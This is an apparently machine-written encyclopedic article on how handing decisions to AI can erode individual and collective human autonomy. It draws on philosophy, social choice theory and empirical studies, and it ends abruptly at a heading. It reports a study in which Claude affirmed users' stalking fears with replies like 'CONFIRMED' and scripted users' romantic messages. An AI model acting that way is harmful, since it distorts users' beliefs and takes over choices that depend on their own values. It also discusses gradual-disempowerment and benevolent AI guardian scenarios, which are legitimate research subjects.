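# Loss of human autonomy and helplessness when AI takes over decisions in society

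## What it means to hand a decision to AI

Loss of human autonomy to artificial intelligence (AI) is the weakening of people's power to direct their own lives, and collectively their society, as AI systems take over decisions that people used to make. Researchers in AI safety, philosophy and public policy disagree about how large the risk is. It can arise when a person lets a chatbot choose between two job offers, a company uses software to reject applicants, or a government agency uses a program to set the size of a pension. The worry is that, even if these systems work as their owners intended, people may after some years be unable to make such decisions themselves or to insist that another person make them.

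Delegating a decision to AI means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. This is narrower than using AI, and it is what matters for autonomy. Census figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, put AI use among US companies with 250 or more employees at 33% in January 2026 and 42% by August. These figures don't show how many decisions have been delegated, because they count a firm that drafts its emails with AI the same as one that lets AI set its prices.

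### Degrees of delegation

Suppose a woman who works irregular shifts in a warehouse applies for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The benefit office has to work out what she earns in a typical month, whether that falls below the limit, and how much to pay her. An officer used to do this from applicants' payslips.

At the lowest degree of delegation, AI provides information and a person decides. For example, a system collects a woman's payslips and tax records, flags that her March wages were double her February wages, and puts a one-page summary on the screen of the officer deciding her case. The officer now reads the summary instead of the file, so if the summary omits a note from her employer that March included back pay, the officer will probably never learn of it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux,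 2026) describes a closely related problem called "AI agenda control", in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose among them.

At the next level, AI recommends a decision. The screen now shows a proposed refusal and the reason, that her income is over the limit, and the officer can accept it or change it. The officer still formally decides, but how much they decide in practice depends a lot on how the office runs. If officers have forty files a day and can accept with one click but must fill in a form whenever they disagree, most recommendations will go through unread. People often defer to automated recommendations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, and there is growing evidence that AI also weakens their sense of responsibility for what follows. The definition of delegation needs the words "in effect" to cover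 such cases.

In the next arrangement, AI decides unless a person objects. The system refuses the claim, and the refusal letter goes out after five working days unless an officer stops it. The officer may see the same screen as when AI only recommends, but doing nothing now has a different result. If the officer is off sick, the claimant gets a refusal, whereas before the claim would have stayed undecided.

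Finally, AI decides alone, and the letter goes out at once without an officer seeing it. People still play some part, since a legislature set the income limit, a manager bought the software, and somebody may hear an appeal. But they have handed over the individual decision, including the awkward judgment about whether March was a typical month.

The degree of delegation alone is a poor guide to how much people have lost. An office that lets the system approve claims on its own but sends every refusal to an officer has delegated thousands of decisions that hardly any claimant would want to contest. It also matters who chose to delegate. The warehouse worker made no such choice. Software now decides her claim instead of an official, and she has lost the chance to persuade a person. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apply at all is delegating her own decision.

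### Autonomy, agency, power and welfare

Four words do most of the work in arguments about delegation, and writers often let them run together.

Autonomy basically means self-government. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of a book on automated decision systems, describe this as people developing their own sense of value, deciding what matters most to them and acting accordingly. They distinguish the capacity for self-government from its exercise, since a hostage has the capacity but cannot use it. They also distinguish local from global autonomy. Their character Ali runs her life much as she pleases, but her employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at work. Bari, who is poor and lives in an isolated community, must care for her relatives, cook for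 the family and obey her husband, but she has considerable freedom in how she does these things, so her autonomy is only local.

The distinction applies fairly directly to AI. A man who lets software pick his route, dinner and music has given up a lot of local autonomy but perhaps no global autonomy. It would be more troubling if AI put people in Bari's position, where they make plenty of small choices inside an app while systems they have no say over decide whether they get a flat, a loan or a job.

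Agency is the ability to act on purpose. Some writers use the word more broadly. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, calls it in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) the capacity that lets people "set and pursue every other value". That definition covers most of what philosophers mean by autonomy. The narrower sense is useful because a person can have agency without autonomy. Rubel and colleagues describe an employer who lies to an employee that the company will fail unless she works unpaid hours. She stays late deliberately because she wants to keep the company going, but her choice is not autonomous because it rests on a deception. An AI system that misinforms its user could likewise leave them with agency but not autonomy.

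Power is the ability to affect what happens, including what other people do. The housing claimant may know exactly what she wants and still have no power over the office. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring power in groups with a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. They look for decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everybody else wants. If refusing housing benefit once required the signatures of an officer and a supervisor, those two people formed the smallest decisive coalition. If AI now decides alone, the AI system is the only member. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how large these smallest coalitions are, who belongs to them and how decisive coalitions are distributed. On their account, humans can lose power because fewer of them hold deciding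 roles, because AI systems gain such roles, or through agenda control, meaning control over which options are considered. The measure is harder to apply when AI only makes recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation still counts as a member of the coalition under the formal rules, so somebody has to judge whether the officer is really deciding.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes, including their health, income and comfort, and it can rise while their control falls. Suppose the AI system pays the warehouse worker the right amount within a day, where officers took six weeks and sometimes got it wrong, but no one in the office can now explain or change a decision. She is better off but has less control than before. This is why Boudreaux warns that a loss of agency might feel like a convenience rather than a loss. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe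 an extreme case they call ikigai risks, after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. People are safe and materially comfortable but without purpose, because AI is better than they are at everything that used to give their lives meaning. Grey and Segerie offer no evidence that anyone lives in this scenario yet.

Contentment is therefore weak evidence that people still have their autonomy. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee whose boss keeps promoting others over her head, and who comes to feel that the management jobs were not very attractive anyway. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, because people have scaled them down to fit the options available. But many people hand their tax return to an accountant because they would rather spend the weekend on something else, and a person who gives a dull task to an AI system for that reason is exercising her autonomy. She loses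 autonomy when she did not choose to delegate, did not understand the delegation, or cannot reverse it.

### The MIT definition

Many discussions of the subject borrow their wording from the AI Risk Repository, a public database led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. Group 5.2 is "Loss of human agency and autonomy". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which presents the database, defines this group as "Humans delegating key decisions to AI systems", or as decisions by AI systems that "diminish human control and autonomy". As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape "a fulfilling life trajectory", or become "cognitively enfeebled".

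That definition combines an act (handing over decisions), a feeling (disempowerment) and the loss of a capacity (mental skill), but each can occur without the others. An experienced benefits officer may hand hundreds of decisions to the system, feel entirely in charge, and still be able to work out a claim by hand. A claimant may feel powerless in front of an office that has no computers. An officer whose judgment has declined may not notice. The word "potentially" before the consequences is important because the definition includes a hypothesis, that delegating decisions leads people to feel powerless or lose skill. Surveys in which people report feeling powerless about AI and experiments on declining skill measure different consequences, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

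The database also puts related problems in other groups. Overreliance on AI is in group 5.1, the concentration of power among those who control AI is in 6.1, and job loss is in 6.2. A worker who loses her job, and with it her say in how the firm is run, might therefore not appear under loss of agency.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists rated 24 groups of AI risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They did not place loss of agency among the five groups they expected to do the most severe harm by 2030, although they did include power centralization. They gave each of the 24 groups more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The five-year horizon probably favours sudden harms over slow ones. The severity scale also had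 levels for harm to rights and democratic institutions, but deaths and financial losses are easier to picture.

Saeri and colleagues reviewed the public documents of the world's 100 largest companies and found that 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI as a risk, but only 4, all in the information sector, acknowledged loss of human agency. Companies may still manage risks that they don't mention in these documents.

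### Why people delegate

Mostly people delegate for good reasons. The system is more accurate, or faster, or cheaper, and sometimes all of these.

Medical diagnosis provides a recent example of AI's accuracy. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that directs a simulated panel of clinical experts through a case. Earlier comparisons of AI with doctors tended to use multiple-choice questions. This test, described by Nori, Daswani and colleagues in *SDBench*, starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. The system or the physician then asks questions and orders tests step by step, and gives a final diagnosis when ready. A separate program, the gatekeeper, replies from the full case record, or makes up a realistic result if the record has none. Another program grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with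 4 and 5 counting as correct.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Journals publish such cases because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer these patients to a specialist, so the gap is larger than an ordinary clinic would see. But the system also led by 80% to 47% on more typical emergency cases. Its diagnostic work-ups cost less than the doctors', The Express Tribune reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The comparison was simulated and involved individual physicians without specialist teams, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft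 plans a study at a Boston hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported another study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

Numbers like these push a hospital towards higher degrees of delegation. Suppose the rates of 83% and 36% held for a system and a physician looking at the same hundred patients. A physician who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would correct at most 17 errors and introduce at least 47. Her veto helps only if she can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes, which is a separate skill. A hospital that doubts she has it will be tempted to remove the veto.

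Speed can also leave AI to decide alone. A driverless car has to brake before any passenger could approve it, so in such cases "AI decides unless a person objects" amounts to "AI decides alone". People may also hand over decisions to save money, even when the AI's accuracy is in doubt. An entry in the MIT database, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, describes medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients and recommended wrong prescriptions. According to the entry, people continue to hand over control because the systems are still as effective as human decision-making, or cheaper.

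### From delegation to helplessness

If the reasons for delegating are this good, a critic needs to explain what goes wrong afterwards. The usual explanation is that delegation makes people lose skill or leverage, which takes away their power to reverse the delegation and leaves them helpless. Leverage is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, spending or cooperation. Helplessness is the expectation that nothing one does will affect the outcome, and the passivity that follows.

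If the housing office let the system decide alone for ten years, officers who could judge an irregular income might retire with nobody trained to replace them, which is the loss of skill. The remaining staff might lose their leverage, because a strike would no longer stop payments. The local council might then vote to bring back human decisions and find that it has no one to make them. Claimants, having seen a few appeals fail, might stop appealing.

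Moon and Boudreaux point to several theories in which the third step has a threshold, beyond which human decision-making has eroded so far that people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim it. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that this could happen to whole societies step by step, without a sudden takeover by machines. Part of the danger is that no single change along the way looks catastrophic. Moon and Boudreaux also note that no widely accepted measure of the erosion exists, so an office or a country could currently pass such a threshold without knowing it.

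Each step in the chain is a separate empirical hypothesis that could be wrong. The housing office could have human officers decide a tenth of its claims, so that somebody always knows how to do it. The staff could lose their leverage while voters keep theirs. The last step seems the least certain, because if losing control feels like a convenience, as Boudreaux suggests it could, people may lose the power to reverse a delegation without ever feeling helpless.

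## Individual autonomy and collective autonomy

When a council hands its housing claims to software, the claimants may lose something, and so may the voters who elected the council if it can no longer change how the software works. The voters would lose collective autonomy, which is a group's ability to set, contest and revise the arrangements it lives under. Individual autonomy is a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them. Either kind can grow while the other shrinks, so an argument that AI damages one does not establish that it damages the other.

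### Owning one's motives and having real options

Some philosophers hold that individual autonomy depends on what goes on in a person's mind. Rubel and colleagues call this psychological autonomy and take as their example the philosopher John Christman's theory, which requires competence and authenticity. A competent person has basic values, can form effective intentions to act on them, and can examine them critically. Her values are authentic if she would not feel alienated from them after reflecting at length, including on how she came to hold them. She would be alienated from them if she could not fit them into an acceptable story of who she is. The theory doesn't restrict the content of her values, so a nun and a stockbroker could both be autonomous.

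The philosopher Marina Oshana treats personal autonomy as real power to run one's own life, which depends on one's circumstances. A person needs some security against other people's whims, freedom to hold values that powerful people dislike, enough financial independence that nobody can control her through money, and information that isn't seriously misleading. She also needs a decent range of options, because someone who can only choose between eating bland food now and eating it later does not control her diet.

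Oshana's best-known case is a woman who chooses to be the "angel of the house". She values serving her husband, has thought about why, and finds the life gratifying. But she has no say over the family's money and no skills or connections that would let her leave. She passes Christman's test for autonomy, but Oshana says she lacks it. Oshana also describes a successful, independent professional who longs to live like the angel instead. Oshana counts her as autonomous, while Christman would not, because she is alienated from her life.

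Rubel and colleagues do not choose between the two theories. They point out that both usually condemn the same treatment of people, even where they explain the wrong differently, and they treat both kinds of autonomy as worth protecting. That is a sensible way to judge an employer or a government agency, but AI assistants could make cases where the theories disagree much more common. Suppose a man lets an assistant run his money, his diary and most of his correspondence, and on reflection is glad he did. Christman would probably consider him autonomous, unless the assistant had also distorted his reflection. Oshana would ask whether he could still manage without the assistant, and whether the company behind it can change what it does without asking him.

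### Having only a say

A person can decide her own career, but as a voter she has only a say in the result, which would nearly always have been the same without her vote. Critics of democratic autonomy, such as the philosopher Niko Kolodny, doubt that having a say amounts to governing oneself. If they are right, replacing a parliament with software might make people less equal or worse governed, but it could not reduce their autonomy, because they already had none in politics.

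In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl find two complaints in this objection, one about causation and one about control. They answer the first by arguing that a cause need not be decisive. A vote for the winner contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without it. On the second, they concede that no citizen controls the state, but they deny that authorship always requires control. If two people decide together to paint their house blue, and do it, they are joint authors of its colour although neither settled it alone.

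What makes them joint authors is a joint intention, which Lovett and Zuehl define by adapting the philosopher Michael Bratman's work. A group has a joint intention to do something when three conditions hold:

1. Each member aims at the group's doing it.
2. Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible.
3. Most members are disposed to do their part just in case they think enough others will do theirs for it to help.

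If these attitudes bring about the result in the normal way, the members are its joint authors. Suppose that in 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create a social security system together with their fellow Democrats, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and would do so if enough others might do the same. Then they were joint authors of the law Congress passed in 1935, because it expressed their joint intention.

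Lovett and Zuehl argue that citizens can be joint authors of a political decision even when each has only one vote in 300 million. Authorship, in their view, depends on how much the joint intention contributes to the outcome, and an intention that millions share contributes a great deal. Each person needs only some influence of their own. This invites the objection that a country could then vote on whom each citizen marries, which would make everybody joint author of everybody's marriage. Lovett and Zuehl answer that people want secure authorship of their private lives, whereas they would often lose such votes and could easily have lost the ones they won. This seems right, but every political vote is insecure in the same way, so joint authorship is a more fragile good than individual authorship.

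They also accept that people who lose a vote do not author the policy that wins, though they can still share in authoring its general character. For example, Britons who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may all intend that it exist. A party that loses this year may also have shaped older laws that are still in force, but a group that never wins has little share in those laws or in the general character of policy.

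The argument is weakest in assuming that real voters have such intentions. Lovett and Zuehl's Social Security example is hypothetical. Many people vote from habit or to keep someone out of office, and Lovett and Zuehl say that if most citizens are as ignorant and partisan as many political scientists think, they get much less of the value of self-government. The argument therefore establishes that collective autonomy is possible, but how much of it a given country has, and so how much AI could take away, is an empirical question.

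To show that collective autonomy is worth having, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity supplies an algorithm that turns information about a society into perfectly just laws. If the algorithm replaced the legislature, the laws would be better and everyone would be equally powerless, so any loss could not come from worse laws or from inequality. They think people would still lose joint authorship of the laws, which they consider valuable. Readers who don't think anything valuable is lost in this case will need another reason to value collective autonomy.

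### Unchecked power that is kind

Republicans in political philosophy hold that a person is unfree whenever somebody else has unchecked power over them, however that power is used. They call freedom from such power non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the view with a slave whose master mostly leaves him alone. If freedom were the absence of interference, this slave would be freer than the slaves of a cruel master, and he would become freer still as he learned to read his master's moods and please him. Republicans find both conclusions absurd, because the master can still start whipping him at any time.

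Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop the republican idea of freedom, builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's comparison of options to doors. Berlin thought that a choice is free when every door is open, including the ones a person doesn't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does so, people get through only because he lets them. Freedom therefore requires that a person not be subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

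Statistics about individual decisions can miss this kind of unfreedom. Rubel and colleagues describe how New York police stopped people on the street more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. Officers frisked people for weapons in about half of these stops and found none in 98.5% of the frisks. Most stops were short, but Black and Hispanic residents in particular could go about their day only at the discretion of the police, which no single stop would reveal. An audit that checks an AI system's decisions one at a time could miss the same problem.

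Critics reply that non-domination is just another name for being safe from interference. If so, a slave whose master was certain to remain kind would have nothing to complain about. Republican theorists answer that improving the master's character and reducing his power both make the slave safer, but only reducing his power makes the slave freer. Much AI safety research aims at alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want, and that is close to improving the master's character. On the republican view, people living under a perfectly aligned AI that they could not overrule would be comfortable but unfree. This is a demanding standard for freedom, and anyone who would happily accept such an AI has a reason to doubt the theory.

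Under this theory, it is also hard to identify the master when a program makes the decisions. For Pettit, only an agent can dominate, either an individual or a body such as a company, and a program that applies fixed rules may not be an agent. Usually the council or the software company can change the rules at will, so the claimant is subject to its power. If nobody could change the program any more, Pettit would have to count the program itself as an agent or treat it like a mountain range, which limits what people can do without dominating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, by contrast, allows that "agents or systems" can hold the relevant power. Lovett and Zuehl argue that their algorithm plausibly coerces nobody, because it isn't an agent, yet they think its subjects have still lost something. They conclude that self-government must be good for more than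 protection from other people's power.

### A good legislature that nobody authorised

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, replaces the deity's algorithm with an imagined machine called Landru, named after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru uses surveys and social media to learn what people want, and almost everyone agrees that its policies are far better than the politicians'. The politicians start to copy them. Eventually one politician departs from Landru's advice with bad results, and an angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all future policy.

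Slater stipulates that Landru governs well. It can change a law the day opinion shifts, whereas voters now have to wait for an election, and it can give every person's view equal weight. If responsiveness and good results were all that mattered in a legislature, a society that could build Landru ought to use it, but Slater thinks authorisation matters too. If an assistant orders new office furniture without being asked, the employer can fairly feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same desks. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, she would not be wronged, but she still would not have made them herself.

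To explain why a society should mind, Slater uses the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide what is valuable and are responsible for the shape their lives take. Slater extends this view to groups and derives two requirements. First, the public must give its authorisation regularly, because autonomy belongs to a life or a history and cannot come from a single decision. A vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would not be enough. Second, the authorisation must be informed, because people cannot be responsible for laws if they know nothing about what the laws say or the reasons for them. If Landru could not explain its choices, the public could not authorise them. Not everyone would need to follow the explanation, as long as some people could follow it and would explain it to the rest.

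So even an excellent AI legislature should not enact laws on its own. It could draft them, publish its reasons and let the public vote. Slater would also let assemblies of randomly chosen citizens draft laws for a public vote, though they would share Landru's defect if they enacted laws without one.

Ordinary parliaments also pass hundreds of laws that hardly any voter reads, and Slater counts electing representatives as authorisation. It is not obvious why a vote every five years on keeping Landru would authorise less. Lovett and Zuehl answer this better than Slater does, by drawing a comparison with small societies whose elders rule only as long as the community accepts them. Members of such a community have authorship of the elders' rule, but not of the elders' decisions. A yes-or-no vote on Landru would give citizens only the same limited authorship, while an election between parties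 with different programmes also gives them some authorship of policy. If Landru had to offer three budgets, with reasons, and voters picked one, that would remove much of the difference.

The people whose posts Landru monitors have no plan to make law together, though a defender could also say that they cause its laws, since it acts on what they tell it. Lovett and Zuehl add that a group may not count as expressing its joint intentions if a third party keeps arranging the world to match them.

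Determining what the people want also poses a technical problem, because the result depends on how their preferences are combined. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters. Four rank three options in the order A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B beats A by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, so someone has to choose between them before a machine can report the will of the people. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use AI summaries of public opinion to help citizens understand one another, but would not make the summaries binding.

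### Choosing to delegate, and taking it back

The obvious reply to Slater is that the public did authorise Landru, in the referendum. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (Stilz, 2024) gives the best version of this reply, although it is about monarchs and global democracy, not machines. Stilz doubts that votes give people much control over their lives. If friends vote on what each of them will order for dinner, for example, nobody becomes more autonomous. Stilz cares instead about whether institutions match the citizens' shared will, including their shared ideas about how to decide things. Stilz accepts colleagues' hiring decisions, even wrong ones, out of a commitment to deciding together, and would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to hire Stilz's preferred candidate.

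Stilz thinks a people who shared a commitment to defer to a wise monarch would be as self-determining as in a democracy, provided that they formed the commitment freely and the monarch stayed within a reasonable reading of it. Churches and businesses often run this way. Stilz doesn't think self-determination requires equal votes, but still favours them because they recognise citizens as equals. The reasoning about the monarch would seem to apply to Landru too.

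Slater and Stilz disagree about whether collective autonomy must be exercised repeatedly or whether standing consent is enough. There is a similar dispute about individual autonomy. Oshana thinks that a monk who lets his order control every part of his life has lost his autonomy even if he chose the order wholeheartedly, and Christman could disagree. Stilz still requires that the people be able to withdraw their authorisation, and republicans would add that delegated power is harmless only if those who delegate it keep control over it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but on terms that she set and can change.

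To take back power from Landru, a society would need more than a legal right to do so. Stilz suggests that an amendment procedure might be enough, but it would protect nobody if Landru worded the referendum question and counted the votes. People also have to be able to act together. Lovett and Zuehl point out that the labourers who built the pyramids could not jointly decide to go home, even if every one of them wanted to, because anyone who started organising would have been executed. A country would also need trained legislators and civil servants, just as the housing office would need staff who could still judge a claim.

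Stilz mentions rebellion as another route in societies where leaders depend heavily on the people's cooperation. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that people would lose this leverage if machines did the work of soldiers and tax collectors.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that authorisation, which is normally conditional, would become unconditional under a superintelligent adviser because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment. This seems too strong. Patients refuse treatment from doctors who know far more medicine than they do, usually because they care about something other than the doctor's goal, and voters could dismiss Landru for the same reason. They would lose that ability only if they also let Landru tell them what to care about. All of these safeguards can weaken while the law stays the same, so the best evidence that a society can still revoke a delegation is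 a recent case in which it did.

### Four ways for gains and losses to combine

Individual and collective autonomy can rise together. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly worked out the question for a referendum on abortion, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban. The public made the decision itself, and women gained a legal choice. Slater cites the assembly as a way to combine a new method of preparing decisions with a public vote. An AI system could in principle do some of that preparation.

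Collective autonomy can also grow while individual autonomy shrinks. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an empire governs a colony but rarely interferes with it. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws and interferes more in daily life. Its citizens can now govern themselves collectively but have less room to do as they please. Republican theorists insist that political liberty has increased, since the empire could have interfered whenever it liked.

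AI rule can also increase individual autonomy while reducing collective autonomy, which is an awkward case for critics of AI. Suppose the deity's algorithm replaced a legislature that had kept women like Bari, who must obey her husband, from owning property or getting a divorce. Its just laws would give her money of her own and a way to leave her marriage, so her individual autonomy would grow a great deal. She and everyone else would lose their joint authorship of the law, but her share in it would already have been very small if she belonged to a group that was always outvoted. Lovett and Zuehl admit that there are weighty reasons to switch to the algorithm in a gravely unjust society.

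In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) warns of a future in which both individual and collective autonomy shrink. Krook imagines an AI far more capable than people that sincerely acts in their interests, and compares the result to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot manage their own affairs. The AI would be the guardian of all humanity, deciding what people eat, whom they date and how they vote. Krook expects people to accept this because it will become illogical to decide for themselves when the AI gets better results. This reasoning assumes that only results matter, but Krook also holds that nothing can adequately compensate for lost autonomy. If so, it would often be logical to accept a worse result in order to keep one's autonomy. The prediction could still come true if people undervalue their autonomy or if institutions stop accepting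 human decisions.

### 101 voters and one adviser

A group can also lose something when each of its members makes a sensible choice and nobody rules over them. Suppose that 101 villagers vote on whether an old flood barrier will survive the winter. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one villager's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

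P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

which comes to about 98%. On average 60.6 villagers get the answer right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority needs a result roughly two standard deviations below average. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

If all 101 villagers follow the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time, each villager's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the majority vote's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because the villagers now all make the same mistakes.

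The majority can become less accurate even if only part of the village follows the adviser. If five people follow it and the other 96 judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy rises slightly, to nearly 99%, because a well-informed source has gained a little weight in the vote. With twenty followers it drops to about 93%, and with thirty to about 90%, so almost the entire loss occurs while 71 people still think for themselves. Followers who care only about being right have no reason to stop, since each is a better judge than before.

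Several advisers would help. If a third of the village followed each of three advisers, all right 90% of the time and independent of one another, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. With five such advisers, it would be right more than 99% of the time, which is better than the villagers managed alone. These figures assume that the advisers err independently, but models that learn from similar data may well share their mistakes. Revel and Pénigaud also cite research in which people who used language models to generate ideas produced less varied ones.

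The assumption that the villagers judge independently is just as doubtful. If they all read the same newspaper, their errors overlap and the majority is right less than 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and the adviser is a large improvement. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would be right more often than even a majority of independent villagers. Better individual judgment therefore does not guarantee better collective judgment. Whether a shared adviser helps or harms a real electorate depends on how accurate it is and how varied people's errors were before they used it.

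None of these percentages measures autonomy. They assume a question with a correct answer, such as whether the barrier will hold. Whether to rebuild it or move the village uphill depends partly on what the villagers want, and until they have decided, there may be no correct answer for an adviser to give 90% of the time. Even on factual questions, a decision's accuracy doesn't determine whether it is the group's own. Villagers who agree to consult one adviser, know how it works and can drop it next year may still have made a decision together, even if it turns out badly. And 101 strangers who vote without ever speaking to each other could reach 98% accuracy while sharing no aim. Talking would help them form one, but it would also tend to make their mistakes less independent.

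## How personal reliance on AI can weaken judgment and skill

A villager who follows an AI adviser about a flood barrier could lose some of her autonomy, whatever happens to the vote. She might accept a wrong answer that she was able to check, or let the adviser decide what she should care about. Or she might follow consistently good advice for ten years and then find that she can no longer judge a barrier herself. Deferring to the AI can reduce her autonomy in a single conversation, while losing a skill through disuse takes longer and can happen even if the AI never makes a mistake.

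### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but keeps thinking about the whole. They measured surrender in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

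In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles each, and 238 of them had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification. People who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time.

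That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without it also gave the tempting wrong answers and got only 46% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Its errors therefore lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and its correct answers raised it by 25. If people kept using it the same way, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would make them more accurate overall. Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to a better reasoner can be a sensible policy. The effect on confidence is harder to defend, because people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

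Shaw and Nave reduced surrender but did not eliminate it. In their third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without pay or feedback rejected 20%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and outside a laboratory people often get neither. It also can't distinguish a person who never thought about the puzzle from one who read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing.

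### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The puzzles had correct answers, but people also ask chatbots whether they treated a friend badly or should leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong in such conversations. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time.

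A person is situationally disempowered when, in a given situation, they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs before the environment when that is not what she values. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and send in an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position.

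A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are or what she did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could give the user false beliefs. In some severe cases, people told Claude that relatives or government agents were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".
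- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI. Typically, people asked whether they had been in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and accepted the verdict.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. Some people came back for every message to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words and how many hours to wait before sending them.

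Relying on AI can put a person at risk of disempowerment without harming them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's reliance on a doctor. The doctor controls which medicines the patient can get and much of what he knows about his illness, so she could easily disempower him, but whether she does depends on how she treats him. Likewise, a man who asks Claude to write a difficult letter to his brother may get exactly the letter he would have wanted to write.

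To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped to find common patterns. When they checked the models against human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, and Haiku had kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. Agreement within one level is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since a conversation that people rated severe and Opus rated moderate still counts as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

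### How often it happens

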